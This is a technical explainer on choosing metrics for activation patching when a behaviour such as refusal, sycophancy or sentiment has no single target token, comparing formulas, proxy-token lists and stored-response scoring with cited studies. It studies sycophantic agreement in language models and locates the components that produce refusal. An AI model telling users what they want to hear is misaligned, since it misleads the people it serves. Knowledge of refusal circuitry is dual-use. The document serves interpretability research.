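# Metrics for activation patching when a behaviour has no single target token

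## What activation patching measures and why it needs a metric

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

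The metric is the number used to measure how much the output changes. Researchers have a good standard metric for behaviours that consist of giving one right word. But a refusal, a flattering reply or a cheerful review can be worded in many ways, and the standard metric has no obvious counterpart for these behaviours.

### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

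The residual stream runs from the input to the logits. It is a vector for each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. An activation is the output of one of these parts on a particular run. A component is any part that a researcher can patch: a head, an MLP, a feature (a learned direction in activation space), or an edge between two of these. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

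### Patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. Everything after that component then recomputes.

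If "Paris" is more likely in the patched run than in the corrupted run, the component carries information that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

A patch can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts partly determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a run on "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that keep track of the language, and may miss the recall of facts altogether.

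The results also depend on the direction of copying. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which of them restore the behaviour, while noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which of them break it. Suppose a component C works only when A and B both supply it with the right input. Denoising only one of them does not restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If instead A or B alone is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it, because the other still supplies the right input.

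Real models contain either-or structures. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when a researcher knocks out the heads that normally do the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so knocking out an important head may reveal less than a third of its contribution.

### From single effects to a circuit

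Write m for the metric. The indirect effect of a component is the change in m when a researcher patches that component and nothing else. For noising,

IE(c) = m(clean run with c patched from the corrupted run) − m(clean run),

usually as an average over many prompt pairs. Raw effects come in the metric's own units, so Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of a denoising patch on the logit difference by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

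normalised recovery = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)].

A value of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score in full.

Each exact measurement costs a pass through the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-level components for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching avoids this cost by treating the metric as a straight line around the clean run:

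IE(c) ≈ [corrupted activation of c − clean activation of c] · ∇m,

where ∇m is the gradient of the metric with respect to c's activation in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield an estimate for every component at once.

The estimate is inaccurate where the true function is curved. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways for it to miss an important component. Attention may be saturated in the clean run, so that the gradient is close to zero even though a full patch would have a large effect, or a component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so that a small error in either is large relative to their sum. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patch. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost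 uncorrelated. Their formula uses the curvature of the metric as a function of the activation, so a sharply curved metric can make the estimate inaccurate even if the model is the same. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched a small sample of components exactly and used the errors they found to correct the other estimates. This reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates.

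Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient shortcut to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added integrated gradients, which gives EAP-IG:

score(u→v) = [corrupted output of u − clean output of u] · (1/k) Σ ∇ᵥm, with the sum over k inputs.

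The k inputs are evenly spaced blends of the corrupted and clean prompts' token embeddings. An edge whose gradient is zero at the clean prompt can still get a nonzero score if its gradient is nonzero at one of the blends. Five blends were enough in the paper's experiments on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges.

The components or edges with the largest scores become candidates for a circuit, the set of components that researchers credit with producing the behaviour. Two ratios then test the whole set. In the notation of *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which applies EAP-IG to refusal and sycophancy, they are

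faithfulness F(C) = [m(C only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

necessity N(C) = [m(clean) − m(C removed)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)].

"C only" keeps clean activations inside the circuit and puts corrupted ones everywhere else, and "C removed" does the reverse. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. A circuit can score well on one ratio and poorly on the other. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), noising only the 20 top-ranked edges left less than a tenth of the performance gap in each of four models, although the circuits that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large.

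Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that faithfulness also has two competing readings. Some researchers want the circuit to perform the task as well as possible, while others want it to match the full model, including the components that work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves out those components can score above 1, which is excellent on the first reading but a defect on the second. The score also depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often shifted it significantly.

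All of these quantities depend on the metric. A faithfulness of 0.9 means that the circuit recovers 90% of the gap in m. Whether it also recovers 90% of the behaviour depends on how well m measures that behaviour. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the corrupted prompt, defines the task.

### Why logit difference suits a factual prompt

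For the Eiffel Tower prompt the usual metric is the logit difference,

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome").

The logit difference is positive when the model prefers "Paris" and negative when it prefers "Rome". Patching effects on it are also signed, so it can reveal components that push towards the wrong answer as well as those that push towards the right one. For sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the score of "Mary", the correct completion. The probability of the right answer is worse for detecting such heads because it cannot fall below zero. If the corrupted run already gives "Mary" almost no probability, patching a head that works against "Mary" can barely lower it further.

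Logit difference is also nearly linear in what the components write. Each logit is the dot product of the final residual vector with that token's unembedding vector, so

LD = (u_Paris − u_Rome) · x,

where x is the sum of the token embedding and everything that heads and MLPs have added to it. Apart from a normalisation step just before the unembedding, each component's direct contribution is its own output's dot product with the same fixed vector, and the contributions add up. (Effects that pass through later components need not add up so neatly.) Probabilities behave quite differently. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4. That lifts a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, and a probability of 27% to about 73%. Identical work by a component would look trivial in one case and decisive in the other.

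Finally, subtraction removes whatever the two tokens share. A head that adds 3 to the logit of every city name doesn't change the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Wang and colleagues found that over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names. Logit difference measures how strongly the model favours one name over the other, regardless of how likely it is to predict a name at all.

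When a patch only damages the model, the change in the difference between the two answers' scores can look like a partial recovery of "Paris". The model strongly favours "Rome" in the corrupted run, so a patch that flattens its predictions lowers the score for "Rome" and narrows the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

### What fails when the model refuses

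When the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model declines and the corrupted prompt is a matched harmless request, no single token plays the part of "Paris". The refusal might begin "I can't help", "Sorry, but" or "That would be dangerous". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) lists nine kinds of refusal wording, including apologies, remarks about the request, appeals to safety and statements of discomfort, and notes that the list is incomplete.

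The rival token is even harder to find, because a helpful answer can begin with almost any word. "I" opens both "I can't help" and "I can help", so the word that distinguishes them may come second or third, while the logits at the end of the prompt cover only the first. Reasoning models delay that word further. Some of the models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues wrote a block of reasoning before every answer, which the researchers had to remove before they could tell refusals from compliant answers.

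Their patching metric was the logit difference between the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. This is a sensible workaround, but it loses much of what made logit difference a good metric for "Paris" and "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60, "I" (on the way to "I can't") 0.30, and "Sure" 0.01. A patch changes the first two to 0.10 and 0.80 and leaves "Sure" at 0.01. The model is as likely to refuse as before, yet the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" drops from 4.1 to 2.3. A researcher using that pair would attribute a large share of the refusal to the patched component, when it only affected the wording. A difference of zero also no longer marks the border between refusing and complying, because the metric leaves out refusals that start with other words.

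The metric is linear only while the pair of tokens stays fixed. If a researcher picks the top refusal token separately for each run, the metric uses a different direction in the residual stream whenever the top token changes. Summing probabilities over a set of tokens avoids this change of direction but makes the metric nonlinear again, because probabilities depend on exponentials of the logits.

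The cancellation is also weaker for "Sorry" and "Sure" than for "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" and "Rome" are the same sort of word, and in this context they differ in little besides the fact at issue. "Sorry" and "Sure" differ in tone as well as in whether they signal a refusal. A component that makes text more apologetic will widen the gap between them even if it has nothing to do with refusing, and a helpful reply can also open with an apology.

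### Sycophancy and sentiment

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is closer to the factual case when the user states a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, because the two answers supply a target and a rival. Researchers often count agreement instead. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses the share of questions that the model answers with the user's stated wrong answer. This measure misses any effect too small to change the answer. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the researchers disabled all attention heads in Mistral-7B and then restored the ones they had ranked highest. The logit difference rose from −1.43 to −0.87, but the agreement rate stayed at 0% throughout. In Phi-4, restoring a single head out of 1,600 raised agreement from 1% to 41%. Judged by the agreement rate alone, the restored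 heads have no effect in Mistral-7B and a large effect in Phi-4. Praise for a weak essay is an even harder case because there is no stated answer to use for comparison.

Sentiment can be expressed in many ways. After "The film was", a favourable review might continue with "great", "moving" or "a delight", and "not" could lead to "not bad" as easily as to "not good". Hanna and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in a task where "diamonds, and other" has two correct continuations, "gems" and "gemstones". They subtracted the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. This metric requires a list of all the right answers, which nobody can write for favourable opinions of a film.

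### Four demands on a substitute

A metric that takes the place of logit difference for such behaviours has to meet four demands.

1. It tracks the behaviour. The number should rise and fall with refusal, flattery or positive sentiment, whatever words the model uses.
2. It ignores other changes. Shifts in tone or topic should leave it alone, and so should general damage to the model. Otherwise, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, a patch may recover the metric for an accidental reason.
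3. It responds to small effects. Most components contribute a little, and backup heads hide part of what the important ones do, so a measure that moves only when the final answer flips will miss many of them.
4. It is cheap enough to score thousands of components. Ideally it is differentiable, so that attribution patching and EAP-IG can use it. If the model has to write out a full response after each patch, 32,491 edges become 32,491 responses for every prompt.

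Heimersheim and Nanda think the choice of metric matters most in exploratory patching, where a researcher patches components one at a time to find out which are involved and a poor metric can point to the wrong ones. It matters less in confirmatory patching, which tests a candidate circuit. The answer there is close to a yes or no, so all metrics should agree, and even a coarse measure such as accuracy can be enough. They recommend computing several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree. They add that computing a metric takes little time compared with the forward pass. This is true of metrics computed from the next-token logits, but not of a score that needs a generated reply. For refusal, logit difference is itself questionable, because the researcher first has to decide which tokens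 count as refusing.

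## Probability on a set of proxy tokens

Refusals vary in wording, but a given model tends to start them in only a few ways. Researchers therefore often replace the single target token with a hand-chosen set of proxy tokens that they take to signal the behaviour. For refusal, these are usually common first words, such as "Sorry" or the "I" of "I can't". The metric combines the probabilities that the model assigns to these tokens at the point where its reply would begin. It is differentiable and takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write a reply.

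### Four formulas

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, p(t) is its probability, R is the set of refusal tokens, and P is the total probability of the tokens in R. Four formulas are in use or easy to write, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same patch.

**One token pair.** This is an ordinary logit difference between one refusal word and one compliance word:

LD = z("Sorry") − z("Sure").

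Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso used this pair in *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), an early patching study of refusal.

**Refusal log-odds.** This compares the refusal set with the whole of the remaining vocabulary:

log-odds = log[P / (1 − P)].

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) introduced the log-odds of the refusal tokens' total probability as a metric that takes less compute than generating a full reply and checking whether it refuses. The metric is 0 when the refusal tokens hold exactly half of the probability.

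**Log-sum-exp margin.** Here a second list, C, of tokens that typically begin a compliant reply takes the place of the remaining vocabulary:

margin = log Σ exp z(r) − log Σ exp z(c), with r running over R and c over C.

The margin is the log of the ratio between the two lists' total probabilities. When each list has one token, it equals the logit difference. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin as the outcome of patching experiments in 31 configurations of models and reasoning modes.

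**Sum of separate log-probabilities.** This takes the logarithm of each token's probability first and adds afterwards:

S = Σ log p(t), with t running over R.

In code, S differs from log P only in taking the logarithm before summing instead of after, so it is easy to compute S by mistake. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so S is high only when every token on the list is likely at once, even though a reply can begin with only one of them.

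### A patch that changes only the wording

Suppose on a harmful prompt the model gives "I" (as the start of "I can't") a probability of 0.60, "Sorry" 0.01 and "Sure" 0.05. A patch lowers "I" to 0.30, raises "Sorry" to 0.31, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The probabilities of the two refusal tokens still add up to 0.61, so the model is as likely to refuse as before.

| Metric | Before | After | Change |
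|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Sorry" minus logit of "Sure" | −1.61 | 1.82 | +3.43 |
| Logit of "I" minus logit of "Sure" | 2.48 | 1.79 | −0.69 |
| Refusal log-odds, set "I" and "Sorry" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Margin, same set against "Sure" | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Sum of separate log-probabilities | −5.12 | −2.38 | +2.74 |

The sum of log-probabilities rises by 2.74 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so a researcher using it would conclude that the patched component is a strong cause of refusal. The two token pairs give effects of opposite sign. Only the formulas that add probabilities before taking the logarithm give an effect of zero.

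The gradient explains the difference. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, and a small change in p(t) equals p(t) times the change in log p(t). Therefore

∇ log P = Σ [p(t) / P] · ∇ log p(t).

Each token counts in proportion to its share of the set's probability. In the unpatched run, "I" has 98% of that probability and "Sorry" has 2%. By contrast, the gradient of S is Σ ∇ log p(t), which gives both tokens a weight of 1, however rarely the model would use them.

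Equal weights can reverse the sign of a component's score. For a set of n tokens, the derivative of S with respect to the logit of token t is 1 − n·p(t). For "I" this is 1 − 2 × 0.60 = −0.20, so a component that makes the model's main refusal word more likely appears to work against refusal. If the probability of "I" rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and all other tokens shrink in proportion, the probability of a refusal word rises from 0.61 to about 0.81, but S falls from −5.12 to −5.52. For a fixed list, S is highest when all its tokens are equally likely and together hold all the probability.

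Refusal log-odds have their own weakness in attribution patching, because the gradient uses the shares from the clean run and those shares change when the wording changes. In the example, the patch lowers the logit of "I" by 0.69 and raises that of "Sorry" by 3.43. Weighting these changes by the clean shares and adding them gives an estimated effect of −0.63, although the exact effect is zero. Averaging the gradient at points between the two sets of logits would remove this error. EAP-IG averages over blended prompts, which follow a different path, so it may only reduce the error. Exactly patching the highest-ranked components is a simple way to check their estimated effects.

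### Saturation

A well-trained chat model may refuse an obviously harmful request with probability P = 0.999. At that level, P is insensitive to patching, because a small change in P equals P(1 − P) times the change in the log-odds. If a patch lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 5.9, P drops only from 0.999 to about 0.997. Arditi and colleagues chose log-odds because they separate extreme probabilities better. Log P separates probabilities near 0 but still flattens out as P approaches 1.

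Correcting with log-odds can make a change look large when it barely affects behaviour. A patch that raises the probability of refusal from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to the log-odds, but the model almost always complies in both cases. Large effects on log-odds should therefore be checked against the underlying probabilities. Log-odds also don't correct for saturated attention inside the model.

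### From one pair to refusal log-odds

Arditi and Obeso worked with Llama-2-7B-chat and 32 prompts of the form "Tell me how to make a …". Half were about a harmful object, such as a bomb, and half about a harmless one, such as a pie. The logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" separated the two groups cleanly. Arditi and Obeso then copied activations from runs on the harmful prompts into runs on the harmless ones.

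Patching the residual stream had a strong effect at the name of the object in early layers and at the last token in late layers, as expected. A more surprising effect appeared in layers 5 to 15 at a formatting token that follows the request. Patching a single layer at that token made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. Most of the effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Six of these heads had a patching score above the chosen threshold of 0.005.

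These six heads had passed the threshold on the metric, but when Arditi and Obeso patched them alone, the model gave a hedged reply. It began "I'm happy to help you with your pie-making adventure!", then declined to give a recipe with harmful or illegal ingredients and offered ordinary pies instead. The model refused outright only after they doubled the heads' contribution.

Although the metric used the logit of "Sorry", every refusal published in the post begins with "I", as in "I cannot fulfill your request". The logit was still useful because it tended to rise along with refusal.

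The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, giving the six heads their harmless-run outputs on harmful prompts, and separately ablated the heads. They report in the discussion below the post that the model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that the heads were enough to induce refusal but that other pathways could trigger it without them. This fits the either-or structures that backup heads create. The result doesn't show that the heads contribute nothing on harmful prompts, because a patch can lower the logit difference considerably before the reply changes.

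In the 2024 study, Arditi and colleagues replaced the pair with refusal log-odds and examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They state that generating a full reply is the more accurate test, and they used generated replies for their main results. They used the log-odds to screen prompts and to compare interventions at many layers and token positions, because those tasks would have required too many replies.

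Their token sets were very small. The Qwen models had two tokens, "I" (as in "I'm sorry") and "As" (as in "As an AI"). The Gemma, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Yi models had only "I" (as in "I cannot" or "I'm sorry"). With a single token in the set, the formula misses refusals that start with a different word. If only "I" counts in the earlier example, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.85, and the patch seems to turn a refusal into compliance.

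### The ambiguous "I"

The most obvious objection to these sets is that "I" is ambiguous. A set that contains only "I" would count "I'm happy to help" in the pie reply as the start of a refusal. In Gemma 2B, "I" was among the ten most likely first tokens on harmless instructions too.

The ambiguity of a single token matters little when the two groups of prompts have very different log-odds. Arditi and colleagues found that the log-odds separated harmful from harmless instructions in Gemma 2B, where harmless replies usually began with words such as "Sure". However, they also removed harmful prompts with log-odds below 0 and harmless prompts with log-odds above 0 from their validation and test data. This is reasonable for studying clear-cut behaviour, but it excludes the prompts on which the metric fails, so the test data can't be used to measure how often it fails.

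A longer proxy removes some of the ambiguity. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't", adding the probabilities of its two apostrophe spellings before taking the logarithm. They also generated full replies to 11,000 prompts and labelled each as a refusal or not, so they could test the proxy against these labels.

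The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals, but its AUROC was only 0.764, where 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so this proxy put nearly a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

Coverage describes how the model words its refusals, while AUROC also depends on how likely the phrase is on prompts that the model goes on to answer. The model answered 37% of the harmful prompts, so the score had to separate harmful requests that it refused from similar ones that it didn't, which is harder than separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Habibi and colleagues also describe the log-probabilities as low even on refused prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 88% coverage if the phrase usually opens the reply. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that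 a proxy works. AUROC on labelled replies is a better test, provided that the prompts resemble those in the patching experiment.

A good AUROC on ordinary runs doesn't guarantee that the proxy stays valid after a patch. Weng and colleagues checked this by also generating replies under patching. They copied attention outputs from harmful runs into 100 matched benign runs, and a language model labelled the replies. Refusals rose from 14 to 58 in Gemma-4-12B, from 11 to 39 in Qwen3-8B and from 11 to 24 in Llama-3.1-8B, all with reasoning switched off. In Qwen3.5-9B they stayed at 29, although the patch shifted the margin by a statistically detectable amount. So a component can affect the margin without changing a noticeable number of replies.

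### Lists that fit one model

Models often begin refusals differently, so a list of openings that works for one model may miss many refusals by another. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) built a detector from common refusal openings and others learned separately for each model. It still missed 20% of refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the missed replies, the model deflected the request, disputed its premise, or refused in words that weren't on the list.

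A list's coverage also depends on the sampling settings. When Howard and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 1 to 2, which makes unlikely words more frequent, the share of refusals with a listed opening fell from 76% to 51%. A researcher who builds a list from one setting and studies replies from another may overestimate its coverage.

One remedy is to build the list from the model's own replies. Weng and colleagues generated replies to a separate set of prompts and took the first eight tokens of each. They ranked these tokens by how much more often they appeared in refusals than in compliant answers, and kept either the top three or the top eight each for refusal and compliance. They compared these lists with their original list and with one modelled on Arditi and colleagues' list.

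For the comparison, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before and after each attention or MLP update and recorded how much the update changed the margin, without patching any activations. They then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones and summed the differences across layers. The results for Qwen3-8B follow, with the totals added here.

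| Token list | Attention | MLPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | −1.94 | 16.73 | 14.79 |
| Modelled on Arditi and colleagues | 0.47 | 15.39 | 15.86 |
| Top three from the model's replies | −0.52 | 15.40 | 14.88 |
| Top eight from the model's replies | 7.73 | 7.16 | 14.89 |

The total gap between the harmful and harmless prompts is almost the same for all four lists. But the longest list attributes about half of that gap to attention, while the other three attribute nearly all of it to the MLPs. Two metrics can therefore measure nearly the same difference in the model's behaviour and still attribute it to different components.

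The longest list contains words such as "request", "illegal" and "provide", which are common early in a refusal but rarely come first. This may be part of the reason, since the researchers measured the probability of the whole list at the first position. Across three models and four lists, the MLPs came out ahead in 11 of 12 cases. The general finding holds across lists, but the exception would have gone unnoticed with only one list. The best reply to the objection is to use several lists, build at least one of them from the model's own replies, and keep the prompts used to build it out of the experiment.

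### Reading only the first position

Many refusals do not begin with a word of refusal. On harmful prompts from a standard benchmark, Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". In the 17 replies they examined token by token, "sorry" was the third token, and the word that makes the reply a refusal, such as "cannot" or the "can" of "can't", was the seventh. A metric that reads the logit of "Sorry" at the first position would read it two tokens before the word appears.

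The first token is misleading when a model starts by complying and declines later, but this was rare. Of 8,512 refusals by seven models, 31 opened with an offer or attempt to help and then declined, typically about 22 tokens in.

The first position also contains more information than its most likely tokens show. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. It predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven models. Habibi and colleagues used different models and prompts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.764. It does suggest that refusal may already be determined at that position even when the proxy score is poor. A researcher can use another method to measure refusal at the same position, or score a phrase long enough to include "cannot".

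For reasoning models, Weng and colleagues took their reading just before the first token of the visible answer. In six Qwen models, the MLPs' contribution to the margin was weak at three points during the reasoning, then rose to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the Qwen3 prompt format still inserts an empty reasoning block, so a reading taken before that block misses the start of the answer. Moving the reading to the start of the answer raised the MLPs' contribution by between 2.6 and 20.0 in all eight combinations of two models and four token lists.

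### Controls for wording and damage

Even a well-chosen list can respond to changes unrelated to refusal. For example, a component might raise the logits of many common words at once, including some on the list. Weng and colleagues tested for this by repeating the measurement on 16 matched control lists of other words. They divided the sum of the layers' positive contributions to refusal by the median of the corresponding sums for the control lists. A ratio near 1 means that the components favour refusal words no more than control words.

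Across 18 pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, this ratio for MLPs was 1.10 in the base models and 4.20 in the trained ones. For attention, it was 0.77 and 1.63. So in the base models, most of the apparent writing of refusal was no stronger than writing on unrelated words. The same control would work for patching if each component's indirect effect were also computed on the control lists. Any component that affects those lists about as much as the refusal list would be suspect.

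To detect a component that promotes one particular refusal word, a second refusal list with different words is more informative than a control list. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, ran a test of this kind on a simpler task, in which a model follows a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In each of three models, they found a small set of directions that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" on every held-out example. When the same rule used "fox" and "owl" instead, those directions switched the answer in at most 1.3% of cases, so they were specific to the words "dog" and "cat".

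The risk is greatest close to the output. In Gemma-3-4B, patches in a band of middle layers transferred whether the rule's condition was true, while patches from layer 23 of 34 onwards transferred the answer word. In their study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search because an intervention there could change the metric just by making the token "I" less likely.

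A patch can also produce a false effect by damaging the model's output in general. Suppose that refusal words have 0.90 of the probability and compliance words 0.02 before a patch. Afterwards, refusal words have 0.05, compliance words still have 0.02, and the rest goes to nonsense. The refusal log-odds fall from 2.2 to −2.9 and the margin from 3.8 to 0.9. Both drops could be read as evidence that the patched component supported refusal, although the model no longer produces sensible text.

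A minimum-mass gate catches such cases by rejecting any patch that leaves too little probability on the listed tokens. Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a switch from one answer to the other only if the two words' combined probability was still at least 0.30. To test the gate, they replaced activations with random vectors of the same length, and only about 2% of these patches counted as switches.

A threshold of 0.30 on the listed tokens' total probability suits a task with two permitted answers, but it would be too strict for refusal, because a helpful reply may begin with a word on neither list. It is more sensible to compare the total with its value in the two unpatched runs and treat a patch that takes it far below both as suspect. The gate would still miss some kinds of damage, such as a broken model that repeats "I" endlessly. Because a gate is a yes-or-no rule with no useful gradient,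 it belongs in the exact patches that check a ranking, not in the attribution step that produces it.

### Positive and negative word sets

Sentiment suits this approach better than refusal does, because favourable words have natural opposites. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used short film reviews ending with "This movie is" and compared the logits of positive completions such as "great" with those of negative ones such as "terrible". This works largely because the prompt makes the opinion word come first in the completion.

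With several words on each side, a researcher has to decide how to combine them. One option is to average the logits of each set and subtract:

D = mean z(positive words) − mean z(negative words).

This keeps the near-linearity of the logit difference. But when the two sets are the same size, D also equals the difference between the sums of their words' log-probabilities, divided by the number of words in each set, so it has the same weakness as S. If each set has two words, and a patch lowers "great" from 0.40 to 0.20 and raises "delightful" from 0.01 to 0.21, D increases by 1.18 even though the review is as favourable as before.

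The log-sum-exp margin would score that patch at zero, but it is not linear. A researcher can compute both metrics from the same forward pass. If they disagree about a component, that component may be changing the choice of adjective rather than the opinion. Neither metric can handle openings such as "not" or "a", which leave the opinion undecided. Listing such words introduces the same ambiguity as "I" does for refusal, and omitting them leaves every review that starts with them out of the score.

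## Likelihood of whole phrases and stored responses

Metrics that use only the first token of a response fail when, for example, a film review opens with "not" or "a". Researchers can instead score complete responses. They store one response that shows the behaviour and another that doesn't, and measure how much more likely the model is to produce the first than the second.

### Scoring a fixed response

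The log-probability of a stored response r with n tokens, given a prompt p, is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

log P(r | p) = Σ log P(rₜ | p, r₁ … rₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the stored tokens before it. Under teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the model those stored tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. One forward pass gives the log-probabilities of all n tokens, and their sum is differentiable, so attribution patching can use it.

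If r₊ is the response that shows the behaviour and r₋ the one that doesn't, the metric is

m = log P(r₊ | p) − log P(r₋ | p),

the log of the ratio between their probabilities. When each response is a single token, this equals the logit difference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies the metric to models that read values off bar charts. The answers are numbers of several tokens, and two different numbers can begin with the same token, so the first token isn't always enough to tell them apart.

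Logit difference is attractive partly because it is nearly linear in what the components write, and m loses this property for longer responses. At the first position, both tokens' probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels and leaves a difference between two logits. Once the responses diverge, the model is predicting from two different texts, so the denominators differ and no longer cancel.

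The metric also depends on the exact wording of the stored responses. As with a single token pair, a patch that only moves probability from "Sorry" to "I" lowers the score of a stored refusal that begins with "Sorry". Storing several refusals and adding their probabilities before taking the logarithm would help only a little, because even a large collection of long refusals covers a tiny share of those the model could write.

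### Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used this metric to find attention heads that control refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse. They built 50 pairs of prompts for each task. The prompts in a pair differ in one word:

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Instructions to plant a bomb | Instructions to plant a flower |
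| Sycophancy | A haiku, then "I hate this haiku. Critique it for me." | The same haiku, then "I love this haiku. Critique it for me." |
| Verse | "Respond in verse", then a question | "Respond in prose", then the same question |

The clean prompts lead to refusals, criticism and verse, and the corrupted prompts lead to help, praise and prose, so in the sycophancy task the patch should make the model more critical. Each model wrote responses of about 128 tokens by always choosing the most likely next token, and another language model confirmed that the behaviour was present or absent as intended.

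They then ran the corrupted prompt p₋ with one head h patched from the clean run, and scored both stored responses:

score(h) = log P(r₊ | p₋, h patched) − log P(r₋ | p₋, h patched).

An indirect effect is normally a change from the unpatched run, but this formula doesn't subtract the unpatched value. The ranking is the same either way, because the unpatched value for a given pair is the same for every head. If that value is −40 and three heads score −31, −38 and −41, their effects are +9, +2 and −1, in the same order. The same is true of averages, provided every head is averaged over the same pairs. But the raw scores alone don't show that the third head works against the behaviour, and ranking heads by the absolute value of their raw scores would put that head first.

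The refusal pairs have a weakness that the others lack. A refusal to help with a bomb may well mention explosives or violence, so a head that only carries the topic from the clean prompt can make that refusal more likely. In the haiku and verse pairs, the stored responses share a topic, because both haiku prompts contain the same poem and both verse prompts contain the same question.

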